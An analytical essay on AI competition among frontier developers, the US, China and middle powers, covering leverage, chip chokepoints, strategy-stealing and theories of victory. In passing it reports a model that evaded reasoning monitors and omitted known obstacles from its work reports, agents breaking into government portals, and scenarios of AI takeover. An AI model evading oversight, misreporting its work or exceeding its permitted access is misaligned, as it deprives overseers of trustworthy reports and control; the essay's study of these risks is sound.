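# What AI developers and states should aim for when they cannot decide the outcome

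## Who has influence over AI and who does not

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. The leading ones are American, and a group of Chinese companies is some months behind. The US and Chinese governments set rules for these companies and compete with each other through them, while firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands supply much of the hardware. The outcome will affect most other companies and nearly all other states, but they can only partly influence it.

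Each of them must therefore choose between working to make AI turn out better for everyone and working to avoid falling behind, since the same money, chips and political credit will often not stretch to both. The choice is serious because AI may come to far exceed human abilities. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes artificial general intelligence as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. *Superintelligence* is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all cognitive work. It might, for example, take a week to design a chip that would take a large engineering team several years. In a 2023 survey that the paper cites, 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would be able to outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people now expect this within a decade.

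### The companies

A *frontier developer* is a company that builds AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google clearly qualify, and Meta also scores above every Chinese competitor. The main Chinese developers are Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), Zhipu (GLM), DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen).

A company well behind the leaders may still decide how soon a dangerous capability reaches the general public. Several of these companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users can then strip out the safeguards, and nobody can recall the model. Open-weight publishing could be declining in China, as TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Alibaba's newest large model, Qwen4-Max, as closed.

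An actor's *position* is its share of capability, wealth, security and say in decisions, relative to others. Its *leverage* is how much its choices can change what others do or how AI turns out. Anthropic's position is strong. The commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts its annualized revenue at $81 billion, compared with about $70 billion for OpenAI. The Netherlands has a weak position in AI, with no frontier developer, but it has leverage because it is home to ASML, which makes the most advanced chip-making machines. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, Chinese chipmakers cannot produce advanced chips in quantity without that technology. A Dutch decision on export licences therefore probably affects Chinese AI more than most decisions by most AI companies do.

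### The states

The United States is home to the leading developers and to Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, and it restricts sales of the best chips to China. China is the only other country with well-funded laboratories trying to build frontier models. It has talent, data and cheap energy, but not enough chips. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps which projects that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic has an interest in this claim, since it competes with Chinese developers and uses the same paper to argue for tighter controls. But executives of Chinese laboratories also complain of the shortage. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* relays a Reuters report that Zhipu has delayed releases because it lost access to advanced chips.

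A *middle power* is a state with a capable economy and government but no realistic prospect of leading AI development. Japan is one, because its firms supply parts of the chip industry but none of them builds a frontier model. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) proposes the G20 without the United States and China as a shorthand. This leaves out Taiwan and the Netherlands, which are essential to the supply of chips but are not G20 members in their own right.

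AI Frontiers is pessimistic about what middle powers can do, because every strategy open to them depends on access to computing power, models and the services that run them, and in its view middle powers control none of these. That claim is too strong for Taiwan and South Korea, since access to advanced chips depends on their factories as well as on Washington. It is more accurate for Canada or India. But even these countries decide how AI enters their own economies, and a great power that puts too much pressure on them may push them towards its rival. Low-income countries have less to bargain with than any of these.

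### How close the competitors were at the end of 2026

The leading developers are so close that their ranking depends on which test is used and in which week. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Among the models available in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 points on this index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 162 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

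Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a lead of 2 points equals about seven weeks of progress. Even that may overstate the difference, because the 90% range Epoch AI gives for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, runs from 145.3 to 148.5, which is wider than the gap between Astra and Fable. On software engineering alone, Fable was ahead by 167 to 164.

All three leaders then released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November. According to Parekh, the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI now tie at about 174. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different scorecard, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Fable scored 65 at its maximum setting. With Fable one setting lower, the leading models tied at 62, according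 to the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

Estimates of the distance to the next group vary more:

- On 3 December Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed frontier. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.
- On cybersecurity tasks, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored where the closed frontier had stood six to seven months earlier.
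- Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate from September of three to six months and suggests that the gap could grow to nine.

The nine-month figure is a forecast based on two recent changes. The United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, and American developers have made distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) harder. Three to seven months is the safer reading of the measurements, but even that range only approximates the gap between the two countries, since Amazon is American and some of the best Chinese models are closed.

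The US and Chinese governments compete over AI but also cooperate to some extent. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September to start a regular dialogue on what the White House calls "super intelligence". They also agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. On 16 November the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Three days later the presidents met in Shenzhen. Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, and Trump told the wider summit that he opposed "globalist" regulation of it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes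 linger* reported that the dispute over chips remained unresolved.

The meeting produced one stated commitment. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both sides had agreed to launch no major military operation without a human involved. In the same interview, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said the agreement had nothing to do with the competition for AI supremacy. As he described it, the commitment limits one use of AI but does not limit the pace of development.

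### Why nobody can settle the outcome alone

If the leading AI developer stopped work tomorrow, a rival of about equal strength would take the lead. This would delay advances in frontier AI by a few weeks at most.

The United States could do more, because it could in principle slow all of its developers together. If it did, Chinese laboratories would catch up in roughly three to nine months unless they slowed down too. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. The United States can try to lengthen its lead with export controls, but these have so far slowed Chinese developers without stopping them, and they work only while allied suppliers cooperate. When Qian asked people in Washington how long a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. China cannot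 halt American development, but it can undercut American companies by giving away models that are nearly as good.

All of this would change if somebody gained a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all others. A state might have one if its AI could locate and destroy all of an adversary's submarines and mobile launchers, leaving the adversary unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Some writers believe that the first to reach superintelligence would have such an advantage. Rendall and colleagues also report doubts about this. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such attacks even by a superintelligence, and others expect spies to wipe out any lead quickly. Nobody holds such an advantage today. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, but it rejects the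 idea of a finish line after which one side has won for good.

Being first would settle little if the winner could not control the AI it had built. *Loss of control* means that AI systems act against human intentions in a way people can no longer correct. According to Veja, OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal and several US government pages in 2026, and other laboratories reported similar episodes. People could still shut those agents down, so these were warnings rather than full loss of control. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligence beyond human control could end up at the top of the international order. It would then matter little which country had built it, and even a careful country in the lead would be exposed to the mistakes of less careful countries behind it.

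### Two goals that can pull apart

*Improving the situation* means acting to lower shared risks or make the outcome better for everyone, even if the actor loses some ground to others. *Preserving position* means acting to avoid losing ground, regardless of the effect on shared risks.

A developer that protects its models from theft keeps its lead and also keeps dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues compared nine broad plans for getting through the arrival of powerful AI and found better cybersecurity at AI developers desirable under almost all of them. A larger American lead over China was less consistently desirable, because it looks less valuable under plans that try to preserve a balance of power.

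In November 2026, OpenAI's goal of reducing shared risks conflicted with its goal of keeping its position against rivals. Anthropic and Google had just released new flagships, on 9 and 10 November, and OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra ready. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes at length from OpenAI's own safety report. In some tests, the model was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, and it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. These results were a good reason to wait until monitoring caught up, but each further week of testing would have weakened OpenAI's position. The company released the model on 17 November, with what it described as its strongest safeguards yet. The date does not prove that rivalry drove the decision.

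The US government faces the same divergence over rules for its own developers. If its main aim were to reduce shared risks, it could bind American companies to strict safety rules and press China to match them, whereas if its main aim were to stay ahead, it would avoid any rule that slowed those companies and tighten the chip controls. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. At the same meeting he agreed to the alert channel with Xi, which may have been possible because the channel does little to weaken either side's position.

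### How much time there is to choose

AI already does part of the work of building AI, though no single figure measures how much. OpenAI classed GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" for AI self-improvement, one level below "Critical", and it is the first model rated "High" that the company has released to the public. Anthropic expects frontier models to help build their own successors. However, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. These findings can both be true because a model can speed up a research team a great deal without being able to replace one of its members.

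There are signs that AI progress sped up during 2026. OpenAI has published an internal measure of how well its models predict text. Parekh estimates from the company's chart that this measure improved about five times as much in 2026 as in the previous three years combined. The chart also includes an unreleased model that is ahead of the public ones, so outsiders who compare released products get a delayed view of the race. The top score on the Epoch index rose about eight points, from 166 to about 174, in roughly eleven weeks, compared with the three points expected from the trend since 2024. However, scores jump when new models come out, and changes to the index may account for some of the rise.

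Faster research leaves less time for choosing because models keep improving during negotiations. At 14 points a year, two years of talks would end with models 28 points beyond today's, about the gap between OpenAI's o1-mini of September 2024 and GPT-6 Astra. If the pace doubled, models would improve that much during one year of talks.

The second is that a lead of the same length matters more. A 93-day lead amounts to between 3 and 4 points at the present trend, and about 7 at double the pace. Anthropic also argues that leads compound, because more computing power allows more experiments, which yield better methods, and AI that does research speeds up this cycle. An actor that expects this will want to secure its position early, and one that hopes to influence the leaders has to do so while the leaders still need something from it.

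Sceptics whom Rendall and colleagues cite reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change an economy. That is a good reason to expect slower effects on growth and armies. It is less reassuring about the race between developers, who can use a new model in their own research before anyone else has seen it.

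## Choosing between a better situation and a safe position

Even a developer or state that wants AI to turn out well for everyone may protect its own position first, because it expects to need influence later and doubts that it can achieve much now.

### The case for preserving position

The most common argument for protecting one's position is that an actor needs it to have influence later. In *Framing AI strategy*, Stein-Perlman (2023) distinguishes final goals from intermediate goals, which are valuable because they promote something else. "Make AI go better" is too vague to act on, so an actor may pursue resources and influence in the meantime. A developer that falls two years behind has no frontier model to test its safety methods on, and its rivals have little reason to copy its rules. Anthropic defends staying at the frontier partly on these grounds. Likewise, a government without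 AI engineers cannot check whether other states are keeping an agreement.

A small actor may also have almost no effect on the shared risk. If New Zealand banned the training of frontier models, the risk would barely change, because the leading developers have their laboratories elsewhere.

Even an actor with a larger effect makes the whole sacrifice itself but shares the benefit with everyone. Suppose a developer spends 5% of its computing power on safety research and publishes the results. Its rivals can use the results and still spend that share of their own computing power on building better models.

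The attempt may even backfire. A careful developer that pauses may lose customers and researchers to a careless one. Export controls on chips give the target country a reason to build its own. Convergence Analysis, a research group, warns that a strategy against one threat can undermine strategies against others. For example, putting all frontier development into one guarded government project would make theft harder but would also make it easier for a few people to seize power. Concentration of power is one of the three dangers that Delaney and colleagues want a strategy to address, along with wars over AI and takeover by AI systems.

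An actor can sometimes protect its position without making the race worse. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. A country that uses AI well in its hospitals and tax offices protects its wealth without adding another frontier developer. It still adds slightly to shared risks, because its payments for AI help fund the next generation of models.

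These arguments are strongest for an actor that can do little about the risk and would struggle to regain a position it had lost. The argument from later influence also depends on the actor actually using that influence.

### Can an actor keep its share by copying others?

An actor that wants to keep its position might not have to stop its rivals from doing anything if it can copy what they do. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) examines this idea for a contest between humans and AI. It starts from a world in which humans control 99% of resources and unaligned AI, meaning AI that does not share human goals, controls the other 1%.

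Christiano borrows the next step of his argument from the researcher Jessica Taylor. The step is to divide the humans into 99 groups, each with a share as large as the AI's. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each should end up with as much influence as the AI, and humans together should keep 99%.

This works only if the groups can copy the AI's methods. The *strategy-stealing assumption* (where "stealing" means copying) is that whatever an unaligned AI could do to shape the far future, a similarly sized group of humans could do something equivalent and gain a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence, such as money or computing power, can be used for almost any purpose.

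The same reasoning could appeal to middle powers, though Christiano was not writing about them. A country with 2% of the world's wealth could adopt AI as fast as the United States does, invest in the same companies and guard its networks equally well. It might then expect to keep about that share without ever leading in AI.

Christiano describes many ways in which the assumption can fail. Several of them matter for companies and states:

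- It is easier to build an AI that pursues a goal people can check, such as revenue, than one that pursues a country's long-term welfare. Institutions have the same problem. Actors with simple goals may therefore gain influence more cheaply.
- Humans have to stay alive, and able to think for themselves, to decide what they want. An AI without those needs can threaten people in ways they cannot copy.
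- Actors with simple goals may find it easier to work together.
- An actor that cares less about destruction can threaten to destroy things that others value.

In the discussion below the essay, Christiano added that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because doing so seemed like a good idea at the time. He also accepted that people who care little about the long term will have less influence over the long term.

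The threat of destruction is especially important in an AI race because a catastrophe shrinks the total, while Taylor's argument assumes a fixed total, in which one side's loss is another's gain. In an example with invented numbers, two equally capable developers each value winning at 10 and a catastrophe at 0. The careful one values a win by its rival at 8, while the reckless one values it at only 1. Either can skip safety testing, which wins the race but carries a 30% risk of catastrophe.

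The reckless developer will skip the tests, because skipping them is worth 7 to it on average and a safe race with even odds is worth 5.5. The careful developer can expect 5.6 if it lets its rival skip them, and 7 if it skips them first. It gets 8 if it concedes at once, because its rival then has no reason to hurry. It therefore gives up its position to a rival no stronger than itself.

Small states also face a problem of scale. A country with 1% of the world's advanced chips cannot get 1% of the benefit of a frontier model by training 1% of one. It probably cannot develop AI the way the leaders do, though it can copy how they use it.

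Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI alignment, suggested in the same discussion that strategy-stealing is better understood as a goal. If it proved too hard to achieve, he wrote, it would make more sense to seek an advantage large enough to prevent unaligned AI, or to coordinate governments to do so. Christiano replied that he had meant it as an assumption for the sake of argument, but he agreed that the goal deserved a better name. Dai's reading is more useful to a middle power, because keeping its share by copying requires access to good models and protection from threats, and it can't secure either entirely by itself.

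### The case for improving the situation

A large market share or a seat on a standards body is worth nothing after a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently removes people from power. Even a selfish actor should therefore care about shared risks it can affect. Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast in AI is not clearly good even on selfish grounds. She accepts that developers are behaving like racers, but their behaviour does not prove that coming first is worthwhile.

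Convergence Analysis points out that a country that built a nuclear bomb did not have to fear that the bomb would escape its control and end humanity. This is an important difference from AI. If the risk of losing control of AI is high enough, it may be in nobody's interest to build the most powerful systems, even if they would give their owner a decisive strategic advantage.

A weak actor has a further reason to improve the situation, because its position depends on the restraint of stronger actors. Suppose Canada keeps 2% of the world economy while one great power gains a decisive strategic advantage. Canada would still have its banks, data centres and army, but only for as long as the great power allowed. Spending some of its wealth now on preventing such an advantage, or on rules that would bind whoever gained it, would also help protect the rest.

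Canada probably cannot restrain a superpower on its own, however much it spends, so the case for trying to improve the situation is much stronger when a weak state can find partners. But merely preserving its position would not be a safe alternative, because the state's wealth would be just as exposed if it spent nothing on restraint.

### Why a strategy needs an end condition

An actor can follow either goal for years without knowing when it has done enough. The essayist Gwern, in *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, raises this problem for people who want the United States to beat China to artificial general intelligence. Suppose the United States succeeds and is a year ahead. China would then know that the technology is possible and have an urgent reason to catch up.

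The United States could use its one-year lead to sabotage Chinese AI programmes, or to seek a ban on rival systems and back it with air strikes. It could also share the technology, or just enjoy faster growth until the lead ran out. Gwern asks supporters of the race which of these they expect and why a government would actually do it. Gwern rejects the answer "the AI will think of something" because the AI's workable plans may be the same ones people have already refused to carry out.

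The same question applies to the lead that Anthropic wants for the United States and its allies, which is useful only if they have a use for the time it gives them. It also applies to governments. On the day the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, Anton Leicht wrote in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* that the language of winning a race hides a lack of clarity about strategic objectives.

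Convergence Analysis defines a *theory of victory* as an *endgame*, the state of the world that an actor wants to reach, together with a strategy for reaching it. The endgame should reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe (one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its future) to a negligible level and keep it there for a very long time. It should also leave humanity free to choose among different futures. The strategy has to be plausible and tell people what to do. Hoping that a technical barrier will stop AI progress would not qualify, because it requires no action.

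The final aim has to be negligible risk, because even a small yearly risk accumulates. If the chance of catastrophe were 1% every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63% over a century and more than 99% over 500 years. Managing a moderate risk may still be a sensible way to get through the next decade.

Early debates about nuclear weapons show why it helps to state an end condition. In 1945 the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted an international authority with sole power to make atomic bombs. He proposed that the United States use its temporary monopoly to force other countries to disarm, with one or two short wars if necessary. Albert Einstein also wanted a world authority, but he rejected preventive war because even a victory would leave Western Europe in ruins. Since both men had stated their goal and how they would reach it, others could compare the costs of their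 plans, which is much harder to do with two strategies for "staying ahead".

One objection is that AI is too unpredictable for anyone to choose an endgame now. An actor committed to one theory of victory could keep following it after events had proved it wrong. Stein-Perlman suggests a playbook with different plans for different observations. A state might plan to join a coalition if the leading powers refuse to negotiate, and to offer inspectors if they agree. Convergence Analysis similarly allows a theory of victory to consist of conditional plans. Where no theory is clearly best, it favours actions that support several, such as strengthening the organisations that govern AI.

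An end condition can be provisional, but it has to be specific enough for an actor to tell whether it is getting closer. "Remain relevant in AI" is too vague. "The United States and China can each check that the other trains no model above an agreed size" is specific enough, because an actor can ask each year what checks are in place.

### Aiming at survival or at a good future

Avoiding a catastrophe does not guarantee a good future. Humanity might survive under a permanent dictatorship, or in a comfortable society that falls far short of what it could have been. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes the aim of surviving, which means avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, from the aim of flourishing, which means making the future better if humanity survives.

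Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) estimates the expected value of the future by multiplying the probability of survival by the value of the future if humanity survives. MacAskill illustrates this with an 80% chance of survival and a future only 10% as good as the best feasible one. The expected value is then 8% of the best. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise it to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much.

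Those figures are for solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. MacAskill says that flourishing is probably harder to improve, and he considers this the strongest objection to his view. He concludes only that the two aims deserve roughly similar priority. The result also depends heavily on the 10% figure. If the surviving future were already 90% as good as possible, removing the risk would add 18 points and perfecting the future only 8.

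MacAskill proposes aiming for *viatopia* instead of choosing a detailed utopia today. Viatopia is a state of society that can guide itself towards the best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. In such a society, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions through careful reflection.

Whether an actor aims only for survival or also for flourishing affects how much it should value its position. An actor concerned only with survival could accept a world run by one careful power. But one that also wants a good future has reason to care who holds power afterwards, and MacAskill names reducing the concentration of power as a promising area of work. Concern about who holds power gives many states and companies a public-spirited reason to keep some influence, as long as they would use it to keep decisions open to others.

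### A worked example

A simple formula shows how the two goals trade off for a single actor. Let the value of the actor's prospects be V = (1 − p) × s, where p is the risk of catastrophe and s is the actor's position. Forethought's formula has the same form, but its second factor is how good the future is overall, while s is one actor's share. Any numbers used here are illustrative.

If p is 20% and s is 100, V is 80. Cutting p by one percentage point raises V to 81, a gain of 1.25%. This actor therefore values a one-point reduction in risk as much as a 1.25% increase in position.

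Now suppose a state can cut p by 0.2 percentage points by giving up 1% of its position. The cut is worth only 0.25% to the state, so it loses by acting alone. If twenty such states each give up 1% and their cuts add up, p falls by four percentage points, which is worth 5% to each of them.

| Who pays the 1% | Risk p | Position s of the state in question | Value V | Change in V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
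| Nobody | 20% | 100 | 80.0 | none |
| This state alone | 19.8% | 99 | 79.4 | −0.75% |
| All twenty states | 16% | 99 | 83.2 | +3.95% |
| The other nineteen only | 16.2% | 100 | 83.8 | +4.75% |

A group of five states is large enough for each member to gain more than it contributes. But each would do even better if the others contributed and it did not, as in a prisoner's dilemma, so the group needs some way to make its members contribute.

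The combined effect of the cuts might not equal their sum. If all twenty states pay for the same research, the second payment achieves less than the first. But if together they control a chokepoint in the chip supply chain, they could achieve far more than twenty times what one could alone. Each state may also lose less than it seems, because position is relative. If they all give up 1%, they lose ground to outsiders but not to one another.

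The formula also helps explain why rivals race. A developer that skips some safety tests might raise p from 20% to 21% and gain 5% in position. Its V would then rise from 80 to about 83, even though everyone else would be worse off. If ten developers did the same, p would rise to 30% and their gains in position would largely cancel out, so V would fall to about 70 for each of them.

The result for the lone state changes if it values survival far above its share. Suppose survival is worth a fixed amount B, so that V = (1 − p) × (B + s). With B at 900 and s at 100, losing 1% of s lowers V by only 0.1%, while the 0.2-point cut in risk still raises it by 0.25%, so the state should act alone. The two effects cancel out when B is just over three times s. A government that cares mainly about its citizens' lives could easily value survival more than that.

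It also changes if the state values position only for lowering the risk. The state should then compare what 1% of its position can do now with what it could do later. Suppose its whole position, used later, could cut the risk by five points. If the effect is proportional, 1% would cut it by 0.05 points, a quarter of what it can achieve today. Even if the whole position could later remove the entire 20-point risk, 1% would cut the risk by 0.2 points, the same as it can now.

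That calculation favours acting early, but influence does not always shrink in proportion to what is lost. If the 1% is the difference between having a domestic AI safety institute and having none, losing it could leave the state with no role in a later agreement. An actor that makes this argument for waiting should be able to say what it would lose and which later decision would be worse as a result.

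### When a seat at the table becomes the goal

Companies and governments often defend a compromise by saying that it keeps their "seat at the table". This can be a good reason, since people outside a negotiation may have little say in it. It can also excuse any compromise, because there is always another meeting at which the seat might be useful. To tell the difference, an actor can write down the following before its next difficult choice:

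1. The further goal, and a decision affecting it that the actor expects to influence. A developer might name the safety standard that its industry will adopt next year.
2. What it would do there that others would not. If another participant would argue for the same standard just as effectively, the seat adds little.
3. The price it would pay. The developer might commit to supporting mandatory outside testing even if this delayed its own next model by three months.
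4. The point at which it would give up the seat, such as a demand that it release a model that has failed its own safety tests.

The seat still serves a further goal if the actor can fill in all four and then keeps to them. If it cannot name a decision, or finds a new reason to wait whenever the chosen moment arrives, keeping the seat has probably become the goal. The actor's record is better evidence of this than its intentions. An organisation that has never given up revenue, speed or access for its stated goal has not yet shown that the goal comes first.

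The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, originally aimed to get the bomb before Hitler did. Gwern argues that once it became obvious that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival project, its leaders should have asked what the bomb was for. Ending the war with Japan was a possible answer, but it was a different goal that needed its own justification and a plan for what the United States would do when the Soviet Union built a bomb too.

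## Measuring how much influence an actor has, and for how long

The worked example in the last section assumed that a state knows how far it can reduce the shared risk. In practice it has to estimate this, and it can easily mistake importance for leverage. A country may supply something that the whole AI industry needs and still be unable to change anything, because cutting off supply would hurt it more than its customers or because those customers could soon buy elsewhere.

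### How to audit leverage

An audit takes one lever at a time. A lever is something that an actor can withhold from a particular target, or offer to it, in return for a particular change in behaviour. The same lever can be strong against one target and useless against another, so the audit should name the target and the demand before it asks:

1. What can the actor still withhold or offer? A ban that has been in place for years is no longer a threat, though lifting it can be an offer.
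2. What would the target lose in money, capability or time?
3. What would the holder lose by carrying out the threat or keeping its side of the offer?
4. How soon could the target replace the thing, given its stocks and any replacement it has already started to build?
5. Does the target believe that the holder would go through with it?

Measuring an actor's influence over a target requires comparing what each would lose if the actor cut the target off. *Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) defines economic power as a country's capacity to harm another more than itself by withdrawing from trade. The paper models a break in trade between every pair of eighty economies. In the median pair, one side lost more than four times as much as the other, relative to its size. Canada would lose about a tenth of its economic activity in a break with the United States,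 which would lose about 1% or less. The model covers whole trading relationships in the short run, so it does not measure the value of a single irreplaceable machine. It does suggest how much a small state risks if its target retaliates across all their trade.

### Why leverage runs out before the replacement is ready

When a foreign supplier cuts off a country, the resulting delay is the time the country still needs to build a replacement minus the time its stock will last. A country with one year of stock that needs four years to build a replacement would go without for three years. If the replacement were already half built, two years of work would remain, and the country would go without for one year.

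Now suppose that the target would lose 10 from each year of delay and 12 from making the concession demanded of it. It should give in only if its expected loss from refusing exceeds 12.

| Replacement built | Work left | Delay if denied | Cost of the delay | How likely the target must think denial is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 3 years | 30 | more than 40% |
| A quarter | 3 years | 2 years | 20 | more than 60% |
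| Half | 2 years | 1 year | 10 | no threat is enough |
| Three quarters | 1 year | none | 0 | no threat is enough |

The leverage stops working for this demand after less than two years, when the replacement is less than half built. A smaller demand could succeed for somewhat longer.

A threat can also prompt the target to start building a replacement. If the target starts as soon as it hears the threat, a holder that waits two years before acting loses two years of the three-year delay it could have caused. The target can also shorten the delay by buying more stock before the holder acts. Denial can still hurt after the delay has fallen to zero, because the replacement may be worse or more expensive than the original.

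### Chokepoints and how fast they can be replaced

A *chokepoint* is a stage of the AI supply chain that few suppliers control and that is slow to replace. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a study of Hungary's battery industry, points out that nobody holds a chokepoint if buyers can get the input through several channels.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the stages using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

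| Stage | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19%, one provider | about 1,150 |
| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip | about 57%, one firm | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor | 90%, TSMC of Taiwan | 8,100 |
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | 99%, China | 9,804 |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest chip patterns | 100%, ASML of the Netherlands | about 10,000 |

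The Netherlands has the strongest chokepoint by this measure, but it has already used much of that leverage against China. Under American pressure, it blocked the sale of an EUV machine in 2019, and none has reached China since. It can still restrict immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that can make chips down to the 7-nanometre generation. But a new ban would not remove the approximately 180 DUV machines that China imported between 2021 and 2024.

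Forecasts of when China could replace ASML differ:

- Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, use ASML's own history as a guide. They expect large-scale commercial use of Chinese immersion DUV machines in the mid-2030s and of EUV machines in the late 2030s.
- The bank UBS, cited in CNews' *Инвесторы* (2026), expects mass production of DUV machines in two to five years and Chinese EUV machines in about ten.
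- China reportedly hopes to mass-produce EUV machines by 2028. In The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*, the materials scientist Ahn Jin-ho is highly sceptical of that date.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as success. ASML had what could be called pre-commercial EUV machines from 2006, but commercial chip production with them began only in 2019. A Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, has shown a prototype EUV light source and needs another three to five years to commercialise it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The light source is only one part of a machine with more than 100,000 components. The Dutch can probably count on their EUV monopoly for about a decade, but should plan for the possibility that their hold over DUV weakens within a few years.

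China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 14% in the second, so a complete ban on sales to China would cost ASML less than before. However, CNews attributes the fall partly to China's drive for self-sufficiency, so China also needs the machines less.

The Dutch position is much weaker against the United States. ASML depends on precision optics from the German company Carl Zeiss, and *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes that equipment makers rely on specialised components from several countries. If the Netherlands tried to cut off American customers, other governments could stop ASML from building its machines.

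Taiwan makes 92% of the most advanced logic chips. Building that capacity elsewhere would be slow, partly because ASML makes only about 70 of the necessary EUV machines a year, and Samsung alone recently ordered about 20. But Taiwan earns much of its income from American customers and relies on the United States for its defence, so few people would believe a threat to stop selling chips to America. Taiwan's influence comes mainly from giving the United States a strong reason to protect it, and that reason weakens as TSMC opens advanced factories in America.

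South Korea's influence comes from memory chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron make all high-bandwidth memory, and Akimitsu's index implies that the two smaller suppliers each have a little over a fifth of the market. Without Korea, American developers could therefore get only about a fifth of the present supply until Micron expanded. To use this influence fully, the South Korean government would have to restrict both SK Hynix and Samsung, because if it restricted only one, the other could take its orders.

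A near-monopoly can also be relatively easy to replace. China makes about 99% of the world's primary gallium and banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024. But gallium is a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Western countries refine about a third of the world's alumina and recover almost none of the gallium in it. To do so, they would only need to add recovery equipment to existing plants. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared, so new producers would probably need a guaranteed price. Adding the equipment and guaranteeing a price would still be far easier than reproducing ASML's network of 5,100 suppliers.

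### Models, markets, money and force

A lead in capability gives a single developer little leverage over its customers, because they can switch to a rival that is about as good. The US government has more leverage, since it could in principle make all American developers withhold their models, leaving foreign users to rely on weaker open-weight ones. In July 2026, Chinese developers' models accounted for about 66% of the activity on OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many models. That is a sign of influence, but the Chinese government could only withhold future models, because it can't withdraw open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

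Countries without frontier developers usually get their influence from control over access to their markets. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes how a country's market can give it a say over how developers deploy their models and what they must demonstrate. Suppose a developer with $80 billion in annual revenue gets 3% of it from one country. Leaving that country would cost the developer $2.4 billion a year, so it might accept an outside safety test that cost $100 million but would leave rather than delay every model by six months. If computing power is scarce, leaving costs even less, because the developer can sell the same capacity to other customers.

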